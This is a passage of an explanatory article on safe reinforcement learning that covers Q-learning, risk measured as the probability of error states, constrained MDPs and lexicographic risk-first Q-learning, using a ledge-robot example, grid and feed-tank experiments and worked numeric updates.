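# Safe Q-Learning with Lexicographic Risk Ordering

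## What is safe exploration, and why is it hard for Q-learning?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning to act well by trial and error without causing serious harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Errors that would be harmless in a video game can be expensive on a physical machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, warns that an exploring agent can break its hardware, or things around it, before it has learned anything reliable.

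Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. In one proposal for making it safer, the agent estimates each action's risk and reward, and uses reward only to choose between equally safe actions. The ordinary algorithm comes first, with a small example, because the proposal is hard to understand without it.

A robot works on a loading platform with a floor of square tiles and an open ledge along one side. It has to reach a shelf five tiles away. The short route follows the ledge for five moves, each with a 2 per cent chance that the wheels slip and the robot falls off. The long route goes two tiles inland, runs parallel to the ledge and comes back, taking nine moves with no chance of a fall.

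### The decision problem

The usual mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build it from five parts:

- a set of states, where a state s describes the agent's situation (here, the tile the robot stands on);
- a set of actions, where an action a is something the agent can do (move north, south, east or west);
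- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r for each action in each state (here 1 for reaching the shelf and 0 for everything else);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its face value.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. If the robot's wheels grew more slippery as they heated up, knowing its tile would no longer be enough to predict what happens next, and the designer would have to add wheel temperature to the state.

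A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the inland route gets the reward on its ninth move, so the reward is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.430. On the ledge route, it gets the reward on its fifth move, so the reward is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. But the robot survives all five moves only 90.4 per cent of the time, so the expected value is about 0.593. A robot that maximises expected discounted reward will therefore choose the ledge route, even though it falls there about once in every ten runs.

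### The Q-learning update

The calculation above used the slip probability. The robot does not have it, and Q-learning is a way of managing without. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. That number estimates the expected discounted reward after taking a in s and acting well from then on. (Its usual name is the Q-value. "Reward value" is a better name here, since a risk value will soon stand beside it.) After each move the agent corrects one entry, by the rule that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed:

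Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state where it ended up. The maximum runs over all actions b available in s′, so it is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate.

Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and α = 0.5. The first time the robot rolls from the last tile onto the shelf, it receives a reward of 1 and the run, or episode, ends. There is no future reward to add, so the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. On a later run, the robot moves onto the last tile from the one before it. The reward is 0, but the best entry at the new tile is 0.5, so the entry for this move becomes 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.225. Value spreads backwards from the shelf,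 tile by tile. Once the table is accurate, the robot only has to choose the move with the highest entry at each tile.

An agent that always took its current best action from the start would learn badly, because it would repeat the first route that worked and never find out about the others. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes as taking a random action with a small probability ε and the current best action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, the agent takes each direction other than the best one 2.5 per cent of the time.

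One of those directions can be over the ledge. García and Fernández call most exploration methods of this sort "blind to the risk of actions". Over five decisions beside the ledge, the chance of at least one random step off it is about 12 per cent, not counting slips. That chance doesn't fall with experience as long as ε stays at 0.1. The table's values also leave out this risk. The update uses the maximum over next actions, so it values each tile as though the robot would choose perfectly from there on. Q-learning can therefore give a path along an edge a very high value even though the agent keeps stepping off when it follows that path.

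### Finding out about the ledge by falling

With these rewards, the robot hardly learns that the ledge is dangerous. A fall ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the table entry for that move started at 0, so the update leaves it unchanged. In the table, falling looks the same as a move the robot has never tried. It starts to look worse only after other moves have led to rewards and their entries have risen above 0.

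A designer can speed this up with a penalty, say a reward of −1 for a fall. One fall then lowers the entry to −0.5, and the robot will avoid that move except when it explores. But a table does not generalise, so the robot has learned about only one move from one tile. The next tile has its own entry, still at zero, and only another fall can correct it.

Slips are worse because they are rare. A move with a 2 per cent chance of disaster looks harmless until the first disaster, which takes 50 tries on average. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point (one standard error) takes nearly 800 tries, including about 16 disasters, for a single move on a single tile. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. They conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid such states completely without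 some outside knowledge, such as advice from a teacher.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning has the same requirement in an extreme form. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and, for each action in each state, the learning rates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Roughly, the infinite sum lets the agent overcome any early mistake, and the finite sum of squares lets the noise die away. Because each learning rate is below 1, the sum can be infinite only if the agent never stops trying the action. To meet this condition, the agent has to take every action in every state infinitely often, including driving off the ledge.

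Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this "may be considered a strong condition", but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a stochastic environment under a weaker one. Shrinking ε over time does not remove the difficulty. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) lets the probability of exploring in each state fall to zero but requires its sum over time to be infinite, so random steps become rarer but never stop.

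Training doesn't have to follow the theorem literally. Nobody runs a robot forever, and a few falls are enough to show that driving straight off a ledge is a bad idea. But in practice too, the more precisely an agent must estimate a small chance of failure, the more failures it must normally experience.

### Error states, risk and the constrained MDP

Penalties are also hard to choose and interpret. In the example, the ledge route scores slightly higher than the inland route, at 0.435 against 0.430, when the penalty for falling is 2, but the inland route scores higher when the penalty is 2.1. A designer could not have guessed where the switch would come, and cannot infer the one-in-ten chance of a fall from either penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) raise this objection in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They also think it inappropriate to measure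 an explosion that may kill people on the same scale as a chemical plant's yield, which the reward represents.

An error state is a state that counts as a safety failure, and entering it ends the episode. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) distinguishes error states, which stop the agent with damage or injury to itself, the learning system or something outside, from other terminal states, which stop it normally. In the ledge example, the ground below the ledge is an error state, and the shelf is a normal terminal state.

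Risk is then the probability of ever entering an error state when the agent follows a given policy. For a policy π and a starting state s, Geibel and Wysotzki write

ρ^π(s) = P(the agent enters an error state at some step, starting from s and following π).

An error state has risk 1 and a normal terminal state has risk 0. The risk of any other state depends on the policy as well as the state. From the robot's starting tile, the ledge route has a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, about 0.096, and the inland route has a risk of 0. This definition has no discounting, so a fall on the hundredth move counts as much as a fall on the first. A risk value is the estimated risk of taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An agent can learn risk values from experience in much the same way as reward values.

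With risk as a separate number, a designer can put a cap on it. A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more costs besides the reward, and a limit on each. Kushwaha and colleagues state the task as maximising expected reward over the policies whose expected costs stay within their limits, and they call those policies feasible. In Geibel and Wysotzki's version the cost is risk, and the user picks a risk limit ω:

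maximise the expected discounted reward of π, subject to ρ^π(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s that matters.

With ω = 0.1, the robot can always take the ledge route. With ω = 0.05 it cannot always do so, but it could choose its route at random at the start of each run, taking the ledge 52 per cent of the time. Its overall risk would then be almost exactly 0.05, and its expected reward would be 0.515, well above the 0.430 of always going inland. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the best policies for constrained problems are in general randomised. A cap on overall risk therefore guarantees little about any one run, since the robot still faces the full 9.6 per cent risk whenever it takes the ledge. *Physical AI* raises the same concern about limits on expected cost. If every route to the shelf had a risk above ω, no policy would meet the cap and the problem would have no solution.

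### Ranking by one thing first

A lexicographic order instead ranks by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the next. Similarly, many Olympic medal tables rank a country with one gold medal above a country with no golds, however many silvers the second country has.

An agent using a lexicographic order would first compare actions by their risk values and keep only the safest. It would then pick the action with the highest reward value from those.

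The robot would go inland without anyone having to choose ω. The drawback is that it would also go inland if the ledge route carried a risk of only one in a million.

### A safe final policy and safety during learning

Suppose one robot falls 300 times in training and then takes the inland route on every later run, while another never falls, in training or afterwards. Both have learned safe behaviour, but the first robot's owner has to pay for the damage from 300 falls.

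The first robot has a safe final policy, meaning a policy that is safe once learning has converged, regardless of earlier failures. The second also has safety during learning, meaning a limit on failures while the agent is still exploring. Researchers use "safe" for both. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that address only the safety of the final policy. They report that most methods that build risk into the objective are of this kind. Kushwaha and colleagues set the stricter goal of satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the clearest distinction, treating a problem as safe exploration only if every intermediate policy the agent uses is safe,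 as well as the final one.

A real machine that learns around people must be safe during training as well as afterward. In a simulator, a safe final policy is enough, because a fall only means restarting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly, and calls this unacceptable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning offers neither guarantee. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tests DrQ-v2, a strong algorithm that learns from images, on a task where time on grass counts as unsafe. The agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached top performance. Even then it still took some unsafe steps, because its training rewarded a high score and did nothing specific to keep it off the grass.

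A lexicographic order directly affects the second of those failures because it changes which action the agent regards as best. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the first, writing that their algorithms "do not guarantee safety while learning" and aim for a policy that is safe in the limit. This is because, under their epsilon-greedy rule, the agent ignores the ranking with probability ε and picks at random from all its actions, including the one that leads over the ledge.

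## How can Q-learning estimate risk and keep it under a limit?

Q-learning estimates expected sums of rewards, but risk is a probability. To make risk learnable, Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, treated it as a second sum alongside the reward, and proposed an algorithm that keeps it below a limit chosen by the user. Geibel and Wysotzki gave the full account in an article first published in 2005, with a short proof and two experiments. Risk-first Q-learning is a special case of their algorithm.

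### Turning a probability into a sum

At every step the agent receives a reward and a second signal, r̄, which is 1 on the step that leaves an error state and 0 on every other step. An error state ends the episode, so normally no step would leave it. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore add one artificial state to the MDP. Every run enters this state after its last real state and stays there, with both the reward and r̄ at 0.

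If the robot falls off the ledge on its third move, the run produces the signals 0, 0, 0, 1, followed by zeros. A run that reaches the shelf produces only zeros. No run can produce two ones, because the first error ends it. The sum over a run is therefore 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not, and the average of that sum over many runs is the share of runs with a fall. In symbols,

E[r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + …] = 1 · P(error) + 0 · P(no error) = ρ^π(s).

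The agent receives the signal when it leaves an error state, so that the formula also holds for a run that starts in one, whose risk is 1 by definition. The sum must be undiscounted to equal the probability of falling. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fall on the third move would add 0.9³, about 0.73, instead of 1.

Once risk is an expected sum, the Q-learning update carries over almost unchanged. Writing Q̄(s, a) for the risk value of action a in state s, the agent corrects its estimate after each move by

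Q̄(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q̄(s, a) + α · (r̄ + Q̄(s′, a*)),

where a* is the action that the agent currently considers best in the next state s′. If the agent cares only about risk, a* is the action with the lowest risk value.

On the ledge, the correct risk value of the last move before the shelf is 0.02. One tile earlier it is 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.02 = 0.0396, and at the starting tile it reaches 0.096. The robot has to learn these values from experience. Suppose it falls on its first attempt at the last move. The ground below has a risk of 1, so with a learning rate of α = 0.5 the move's risk entry jumps from 0 to 0.5, while its entry in the reward table doesn't change. If the next attempt succeeds, the risk entry halves to 0.25, because the shelf has a risk of 0. Over many attempts, as the learning rate shrinks, the risk entry settles near 0.02.

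The risk table doesn't measure whether the robot completes its task. A robot that stops two tiles inland and never moves again has a risk of 0, as does one that takes the inland route to the shelf, so only the reward values can distinguish them.

### Other meanings of risk

Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk was unusual. They note that most risk-averse methods of the time were based on the variance of the return (the discounted total of rewards in a run) or on its worst possible value. For example, Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) gives a variant of Q-learning that maximises the worst possible return. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, considered that criterion too restrictive for most purposes, but they also wanted agents to account for the variance of the return.

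Neither the variance of the return nor its worst case measures the chance of an accident. On the ledge route, the robot's return is 0.656 if it survives and 0 if it falls, which gives a variance of about 0.037. If it drives straight off the ledge, its return is always 0, so the variance is 0 even though a fall is certain. A method that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return would still avoid driving off the ledge, but only because the expected return is so low. The worst case doesn't distinguish a likely fall from an unlikely one. If the inland route had a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, its worst case would be as bad as the ledge route's.

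Researchers still use these other meanings. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, present a Q-learning algorithm for the entropic risk measure. For a random return X this is

−(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)].

The risk measure becomes the ordinary expected return as β approaches 0, and the worst case as β grows without bound. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) penalises the conditional value-at-risk of safety violations, which is their average severity in the worst few per cent of cases. This makes sense when violations differ in severity. But if every crash is scored as 1, the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is 1 whether the robot crashes in 6 per cent of runs or 60 per cent.

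For an unwanted event that either happens or doesn't, the probability is the easier number to interpret. It is also the number a safety rule is likely to use.

### Searching for the right weight

A penalty hides how much risk the resulting policy takes. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm still puts reward and risk on one scale, but it measures the risk separately and lets that measurement set the exchange rate. Each action gets a score

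Q_ξ(s, a) = ξ · Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a),

where the weight ξ (the Greek letter xi) is zero or more. The agent prefers the action with the higher score. If two scores are equal, it prefers the one with the higher reward value.

For a fixed ξ, the agent updates the reward and risk tables after every move, using the same next action a*, the one with the best score, for both. If the reward table used the maximum over next actions and the risk table used the minimum, the entries for the robot's starting tile would pair the reward of the ledge route with the risk of the inland route, and no policy achieves both.

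The search over ξ then goes as follows:

1. Set ξ = 0 and learn until the policy is stable. This gives a minimum-risk policy. If even this policy exceeds the risk limit ω, the problem has no solution.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount and learn again, starting from the existing tables. The learning rate goes back to 1 and shrinks once more.
3. Repeat until the risk in some state that matters rises above ω, and keep the last policy that met the limit.

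In the ledge example, the inland route scores 0.430ξ and the ledge route scores 0.593ξ − 0.096, so the inland route scores higher until ξ reaches about 0.59. Switching to the ledge route at that point raises the risk from 0 to 0.096. With a limit of 0.1, that risk is acceptable, so the search continues and the robot ends up taking the ledge route. With a limit of 0.05, the risk would be too high, so the algorithm keeps the inland route.

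That answer is safe, but a robot that chose its route at random, with suitable probabilities, would earn more reward and still meet the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki restricted the search to policies with one fixed action per state because these are simpler to learn and more predictable. They called their algorithm a heuristic.

At ξ = 0, the reward value drops out of the score and only breaks ties, which is risk-first lexicographic Q-learning. A very large ξ reverses the order, so the agent maximises reward and uses risk only to choose between actions of equal reward value. Geibel and Wysotzki were not much interested in either extreme. They write that "in general, one is not interested in policies with minimum risk" and use ξ = 0 mainly as a starting point and to test whether the limit is achievable.

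When reward and risk have the same discount factor, Geibel and Wysotzki show that maximising the score is equivalent to giving a reward of −1/ξ for an error. A weight ξ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 2. The search begins with an unlimited penalty and lowers it until the measured risk reaches the limit. A designer could do the same by hand by recording the risk at each setting.

### Two goals on a grid

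The smaller of the two experiments uses a grid of 6 by 6 squares. The 11 squares in the left column and bottom row are error states. One goal is in the top-right corner, and the other is at column 2, row 2, next to both the left column and the bottom row. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. The discount factor for reward is 0.9, and risk is not discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki set a risk limit of 0.13 for each of the 25 squares that were not error states.

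The minimum-risk policy met the limit everywhere and had a mean value of 0.442 over starting squares. Although reward plays no part in this policy, it still leads the agent to the goals, because on a slippery grid the danger stops only at a goal. But it takes detours, such as sending the agent from column 3, row 3 to the distant goal rather than the one two moves away.

A policy that ignored risk reached a mean value of 0.46, about 4 per cent more. It broke the limit in two squares (column 5, row 2 and column 2, row 5). From those squares it sent the agent to the nearby goal along the edge of the danger zone, and any slip towards the edge was fatal.

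The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two. From column 3, row 3, the agent now heads for the nearby goal, as it does under the reward-maximising policy. From the two squares where the risk had exceeded the limit, it heads for the distant goal. The risk is now within the limit from all 25 squares. A risk limit is meant to have this effect, letting the agent accept danger where it is small enough and take a longer route elsewhere. The gain over the safest policy is small in this example, because that policy gives up so little reward.

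### The feed tank

In the larger experiment, a tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two liquids. The column works best if the tank releases liquid at a steady rate of 0.8. But liquid flows into the tank at a randomly changing rate, and the tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 over 16 time steps. The level starts at 0.4, and the agent chooses among 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow rate and 0.8, and it is an error if the level leaves the permitted range.

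Reward and safety conflict early in the run. The inflow averages 1.8 at first. If the agent keeps the outflow at 0.8, average inflows raise the level to 0.74 after four steps, and a little extra inflow then takes it over the limit. A careful controller releases more at the start, which lowers its reward.

Li and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2002 by calculating a fixed schedule of outflows, assuming that the tank's equations were known and the inflows were normally distributed. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one agent to produce the same kind of schedule and another that could read the tank level at each step. They trained each agent ten times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 runs. The numbers below are total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so smaller is better.

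| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated schedule (Li and colleagues) | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller that reads the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reads the tank's level did best by a wide margin, but it used information that the calculated schedule did not. The learned schedule did better than the calculated one at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. Overall, the learning method came close to matching a specialised calculation without using the tank's equations or the distribution of the inflows.

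It also worked in a harder version of the task, where the calculation would have been difficult. The concentrations of the two liquids also had to stay within bounds, and the incoming concentrations clustered around either of two values. The lowest risk the agent could reach was 0.062, so a user who wanted a limit of 0.05 would have learned at ξ = 0 that the agent could not meet it, at least with the information available. Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that measurements of the inflow, or a memory of past levels, would lower the minimum.

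The tank experiment also tested risk in the sense of variability, using an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch with a parameter that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing the parameter had hardly any effect, and the algorithm chose an outflow of 0.8 in all states. That policy has a return of exactly 0 in every run, which is the best possible return and has no variance. It is therefore safe by the algorithm's definition of risk, even though the tank may overflow.

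The tank level is continuous, so Geibel and Wysotzki replaced the tables with neural networks and lost any guarantee of convergence. The measured risk and value also fluctuated from one ξ to the next, and keeping the largest acceptable ξ worked less well than choosing the highest-value setting among all those within the risk limit.

### When risk and reward have different discount factors

The tank experiment discounted neither reward nor risk. The grid experiment discounted only the reward. This is the natural choice for keeping risk a probability, but it causes problems for the theory.

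Suppose that ξ = 1 and that the loading-platform robot starts at a charging station ten moves before the tile where the two routes divide. From that tile, the ledge route scores 0.593 − 0.096 = 0.497 and the inland route scores 0.430, so the ledge is better. From the charging station, the reward is ten moves further away and is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, but the risk does not shrink. The ledge route then scores 0.207 − 0.096 = 0.111 and the inland route scores 0.150, so the best plan from the station is to go inland. Once the robot reaches the dividing tile, though, the ledge scores higher and the best choice is to abandon that plan.

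A table with one preferred action per tile cannot satisfy both. Learning would still settle in this example, because the action for the tile by the ledge is settled first and the action for the station is then chosen given that one. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that learning settles whenever an agent can never return to a state it has left, though the resulting policy may not be the best. On a grid where the agent can return to earlier squares, a new preferred action on one square can change the values on another, which changes the preferred action there and eventually the values on the first square. Learning may then oscillate without converging. In Geibel and Wysotzki's preliminary experiments, the policies oscillated between sensible alternatives, and on the 6 by 6 grid they stabilised because the learning rate shrank to zero.

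One remedy is to let the choice of action depend on the time step. Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Mixed Criteria* that a problem with several discount factors becomes an ordinary one if each state also records the time step. The robot could then go inland if it reached the ledge after ten moves, but take the ledge if it started there. However, the table would need separate entries for every time step.

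A best policy may not even exist when a discounted quantity meets an undiscounted probability. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, consider an agent that must eventually move from one state to another, at a cost of 1, and can wait for free. If it moves with probability δ at each step, it is certain to arrive in the end, and with a discount factor β its expected cost is

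δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

For β = 0.9, the cost is 0.53 when δ is 0.1 and 0.09 when δ is 0.01. A smaller δ always lowers the cost, but with δ = 0 the agent never reaches the goal. So for every acceptable policy, there is a better one that waits longer. Savas and colleagues prove that a policy with a cost arbitrarily close to the lowest always exists. Their constraint requires reaching a goal, whereas an agent that only had to avoid error states could wait forever without violating its constraint.

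### What discounting the risk costs

The simplest remedy for the conflict is to discount risk at the same rate as reward. The score then behaves like a single ordinary reward, and Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence to the best policy for that score when ξ is fixed and the number of states is finite. Geibel took this approach the following year in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), which considers only problems with a common discount factor. Geibel calls applications with unequal factors "relatively rare and very difficult to solve".

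In that paper, Geibel also tested how much the weighted score loses by avoiding random policies, comparing it with linear programming on 20 randomly generated MDPs with up to 50 states. Linear programming needs a full model of the problem but can find random policies. The two methods performed about equally well, and the policies from linear programming seldom used randomness. So the loss on the ledge, where a coin toss would have been much better, may be unusual. However, Geibel added that one can construct problems where linear programming does better.

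Discounting also makes the risk look smaller than it is, which is more worrying for safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ledge route's discounted risk is 0.071, so it would pass a limit of 0.08, although the robot falls in 9.6 per cent of runs. An error on the hundredth move has a weight of less than 0.00003. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted figure is the probability of an error before the run stops, if each step has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it at random. That measure may suit a machine with a short and uncertain working life. For other machines, they suggest keeping two risk estimates, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one to compare with the limit. On their grid, this version found the same policy as the original algorithm.

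The error changes direction if the agent estimates its chance of success instead. The robot's chance of reaching the shelf along the ledge is 0.904, but the discounted estimate is 0.593, so the route looks more dangerous than it is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares true success probabilities with discounted estimates and reports that a correction factor makes the estimates much less conservative.

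### How researchers estimate risk now

Recent work has returned to undiscounted probabilities, now with neural networks. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the probability that a robot reaches its target before it fails. The training value is 1 at the target, 0 at a failure, and the network's prediction for the next state everywhere else. This is Geibel and Wysotzki's construction applied to a fixed policy, except that it counts successes instead of errors.

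The method needs every run to end eventually because it estimates risk without a discount factor. If a robot stays parked, for example, its risk now equals its risk one step later, and any number satisfies that equation. A discount factor would make 0 the only solution. Without one, the correct value has to propagate back from a state where a run ends.

Fontanari and colleagues tested a network on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling while random disturbances push it. When they trained the network on failures alone, with no target state, it classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6 per cent that were safe at a failure limit of 1 per cent. The researchers explain that only the failures were influencing its predictions. Geibel and Wysotzki's tasks avoid this problem because goals, or the end of the tank's 16 steps, provide risk values of zero.

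With both kinds of ending in place, the network raised almost no false alarms and typically missed fewer dangerous states than a method that assumes the worst possible disturbances. Fontanari and colleagues checked it on 1,000 states of the Hopper task, running the robot 4,000 times from each to find the true probability. Its predictions were less reliable away from the training data. They also used it to decide when a faster policy should hand over to a cautious one. They required a 99 per cent probability of success, but the robot succeeded in 97.2 per cent of trials. They attributed the shortfall to the faster policy visiting states unlike those in training.

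A warehouse robot that works indefinitely and has a small chance of an accident every hour will eventually have one, so its risk is 1 under any policy and can't be used to rank policies. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how fast the chance of survival decays. In the long run, that chance shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, and a network is trained to learn this factor together with a relative safety score for each state and action. For example, two policies with a 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per step both have an undiscounted, infinite-horizon risk of 1, but their factors are 0.99 and 0.999, and they survive 100 steps about 37 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively.

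Another option is to estimate risk only over the near future. *RECREG* (2026) describes a Q-learning estimate of the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which the agent compares with a risk limit before it acts. The estimate remains a true probability and can be used to distinguish safe policies from dangerous ones, but the user has to choose the number of steps, and the estimate excludes any accident that happens later.

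## How does lexicographic Q-learning put risk before reward?

Geibel's algorithm combines reward and risk in a single score, so a large enough reward can outweigh some extra risk whenever reward's weight is above zero. Lexicographic Q-learning keeps the two separate. The agent uses risk values to shortlist actions, then reward values to choose from the shortlist. It also has to use the shortlist when it learns the reward values.

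### A donkey with two criteria

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) was among the first papers to study reinforcement learning with a fixed order of criteria. In its example, Leibniz's ass, a donkey stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, and because it is unwilling to lose either, it stays where it is and starves.

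Their solution compares policies first by how much food they provide, counted only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive, and then by the number of stolen plates. All policies that keep the donkey alive therefore tie on food, and the number of thefts decides between them. Without the cap on food, a little more food would always beat any number of thefts, and the second criterion would hardly ever matter. Gábor and colleagues stress that a lower-ranked criterion is useful only if the main one has several optimal solutions.

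The same is true of risk and reward. If every action had a slightly different risk, reward would never affect the agent's choice. Ties are common on the loading platform, since on a tile well away from the ledge the robot can move in any direction and still avoid all risk afterwards. But exact ties may be rare in a task where each action carries its own small danger.

The donkey's cap is a fixed threshold, which makes this a thresholded lexicographic order. A tolerance instead depends on the best result the agent can achieve. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while accepting a trip up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible is a tolerance.

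Ordering the criteria makes it harder to prove that learning converges. The proof for ordinary Q-learning relies on the updates bringing the table closer, on average, to the correct one. Gábor and colleagues could not use this argument for pairs of values in lexicographic order, because a tiny error in the risk table can cause a large error in the reward table. For example, changing an action's risk by one millionth can remove that action from the shortlist and lower the best available reward from 50 to 1.

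They therefore analysed the criteria one at a time. Updates to the main criterion's table don't depend on the other tables, so it converges as usual. Once it has converged, the set of best actions in each state stops changing. Learning the second table is then an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions to choose from.

Gábor and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses, where the main criterion was the result of the game and the second was a quick finish. They used an algorithm related to Q-learning that also estimates how the opponent moves. Against opponents that played partly or wholly at random, the two-criteria player won in about 3.3 moves, compared with 4.2 for a player that learned only from the result. It also avoided defeat in 96 to 100 per cent of the possible endings, compared with about 75 per cent for the other player.

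That second advantage came mostly from extra exploration, not from the ordering. Moves the player had never tried still had their starting value of zero on the second criterion, which made them look quick, so the player tried more of them. When the researchers made the single-criterion player explore deliberately, it did about as well.

### The algorithm, line by line

Skalse and colleagues extended this method and proved that it converges. Their algorithm accepts any number of criteria, each with its own table and its own discount factor. It maximises all of them, so a designer who wants safety first makes the top criterion minus the risk. With two criteria, risk and reward, it runs as follows:

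1. Set up a risk table and a reward table, and put the agent in a starting state.
2. With a small probability ε, pick any action at random and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, find the lowest risk value among the available actions. Drop every action whose risk value is more than τ (tau, the tolerance) above it.
4. Among the remaining actions, find the highest reward value. Drop every action more than τ below it. If several are left, pick one of them at random.
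5. Take the action, observe the next state and correct one entry in each table.
6. If the episode has ended, start a new one. Return to step 2 until the tables stop changing.

Using one tolerance for both criteria is awkward when risk runs from 0 to 1 and reward from 0 to 50. In the supplement to their paper, Skalse and colleagues let the tolerance vary with the criterion, the state, the time and the current tables. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to agents that should follow norms. It sets the tolerance to zero for the last criterion, which makes sense because there is no later criterion for choosing among the extra options.

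Steps 3 and 4 go through every available action. This is easy when a robot has four directions to choose from, but impossible when it can turn a steering wheel to any angle. *LPPG-RL* (2025) gives this as the reason such methods apply only to discrete sets of actions.

The two corrections in step 5 differ. For risk, the agent uses the update from the previous section, with a* as the safest action in the next state s′. This rule doesn't use the reward or the tolerance, so each entry tends towards the lowest risk the agent could face after taking the action if it acted only to minimise risk from then on.

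For reward, the agent uses the ordinary Q-learning update, except that it takes the maximum only over the actions that pass the risk filter in the next state, s′. (The formula in the main paper uses the actions that pass in the current state, s, but the supplement uses s′, which is what the method needs.) The restriction keeps the reward table from including future rewards from actions that the filter will rule out.

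### Three actions in the next state

Suppose the agent has just taken an action that brought no immediate reward. In the state it has reached, three actions are available:

| Action | Risk value | Reward value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.010 | 1 |
| b | 0.012 | 10 |
| c | 0.20 | 50 |

The lowest risk is 0.010, so with a tolerance of 0.005 the agent keeps every action with a risk of at most 0.015. Actions a and b survive, and c does not. The highest reward value among the survivors is 10. If the old reward value of the action the agent has just taken was 4, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the new value is

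0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 10) = 6.5.

Ordinary Q-learning would use the 50 from action c, giving 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 50) = 24.5.

The tolerance affects the result only at the points where another action joins the shortlist:

| Tolerance | Surviving actions | New reward value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | a | 2.45 |
| From 0.002 to just under 0.19 | a and b | 6.5 |
| 0.19 or more | a, b and c | 24.5 |

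The agent has to filter the actions when it updates the reward table as well as when it acts, so the update can't use the ordinary maximum over all actions. To see why, suppose the agent first has to choose between two equally safe actions. One leads to the state in the example, and the other leads to a state where the best acceptable action has a reward value of 20.

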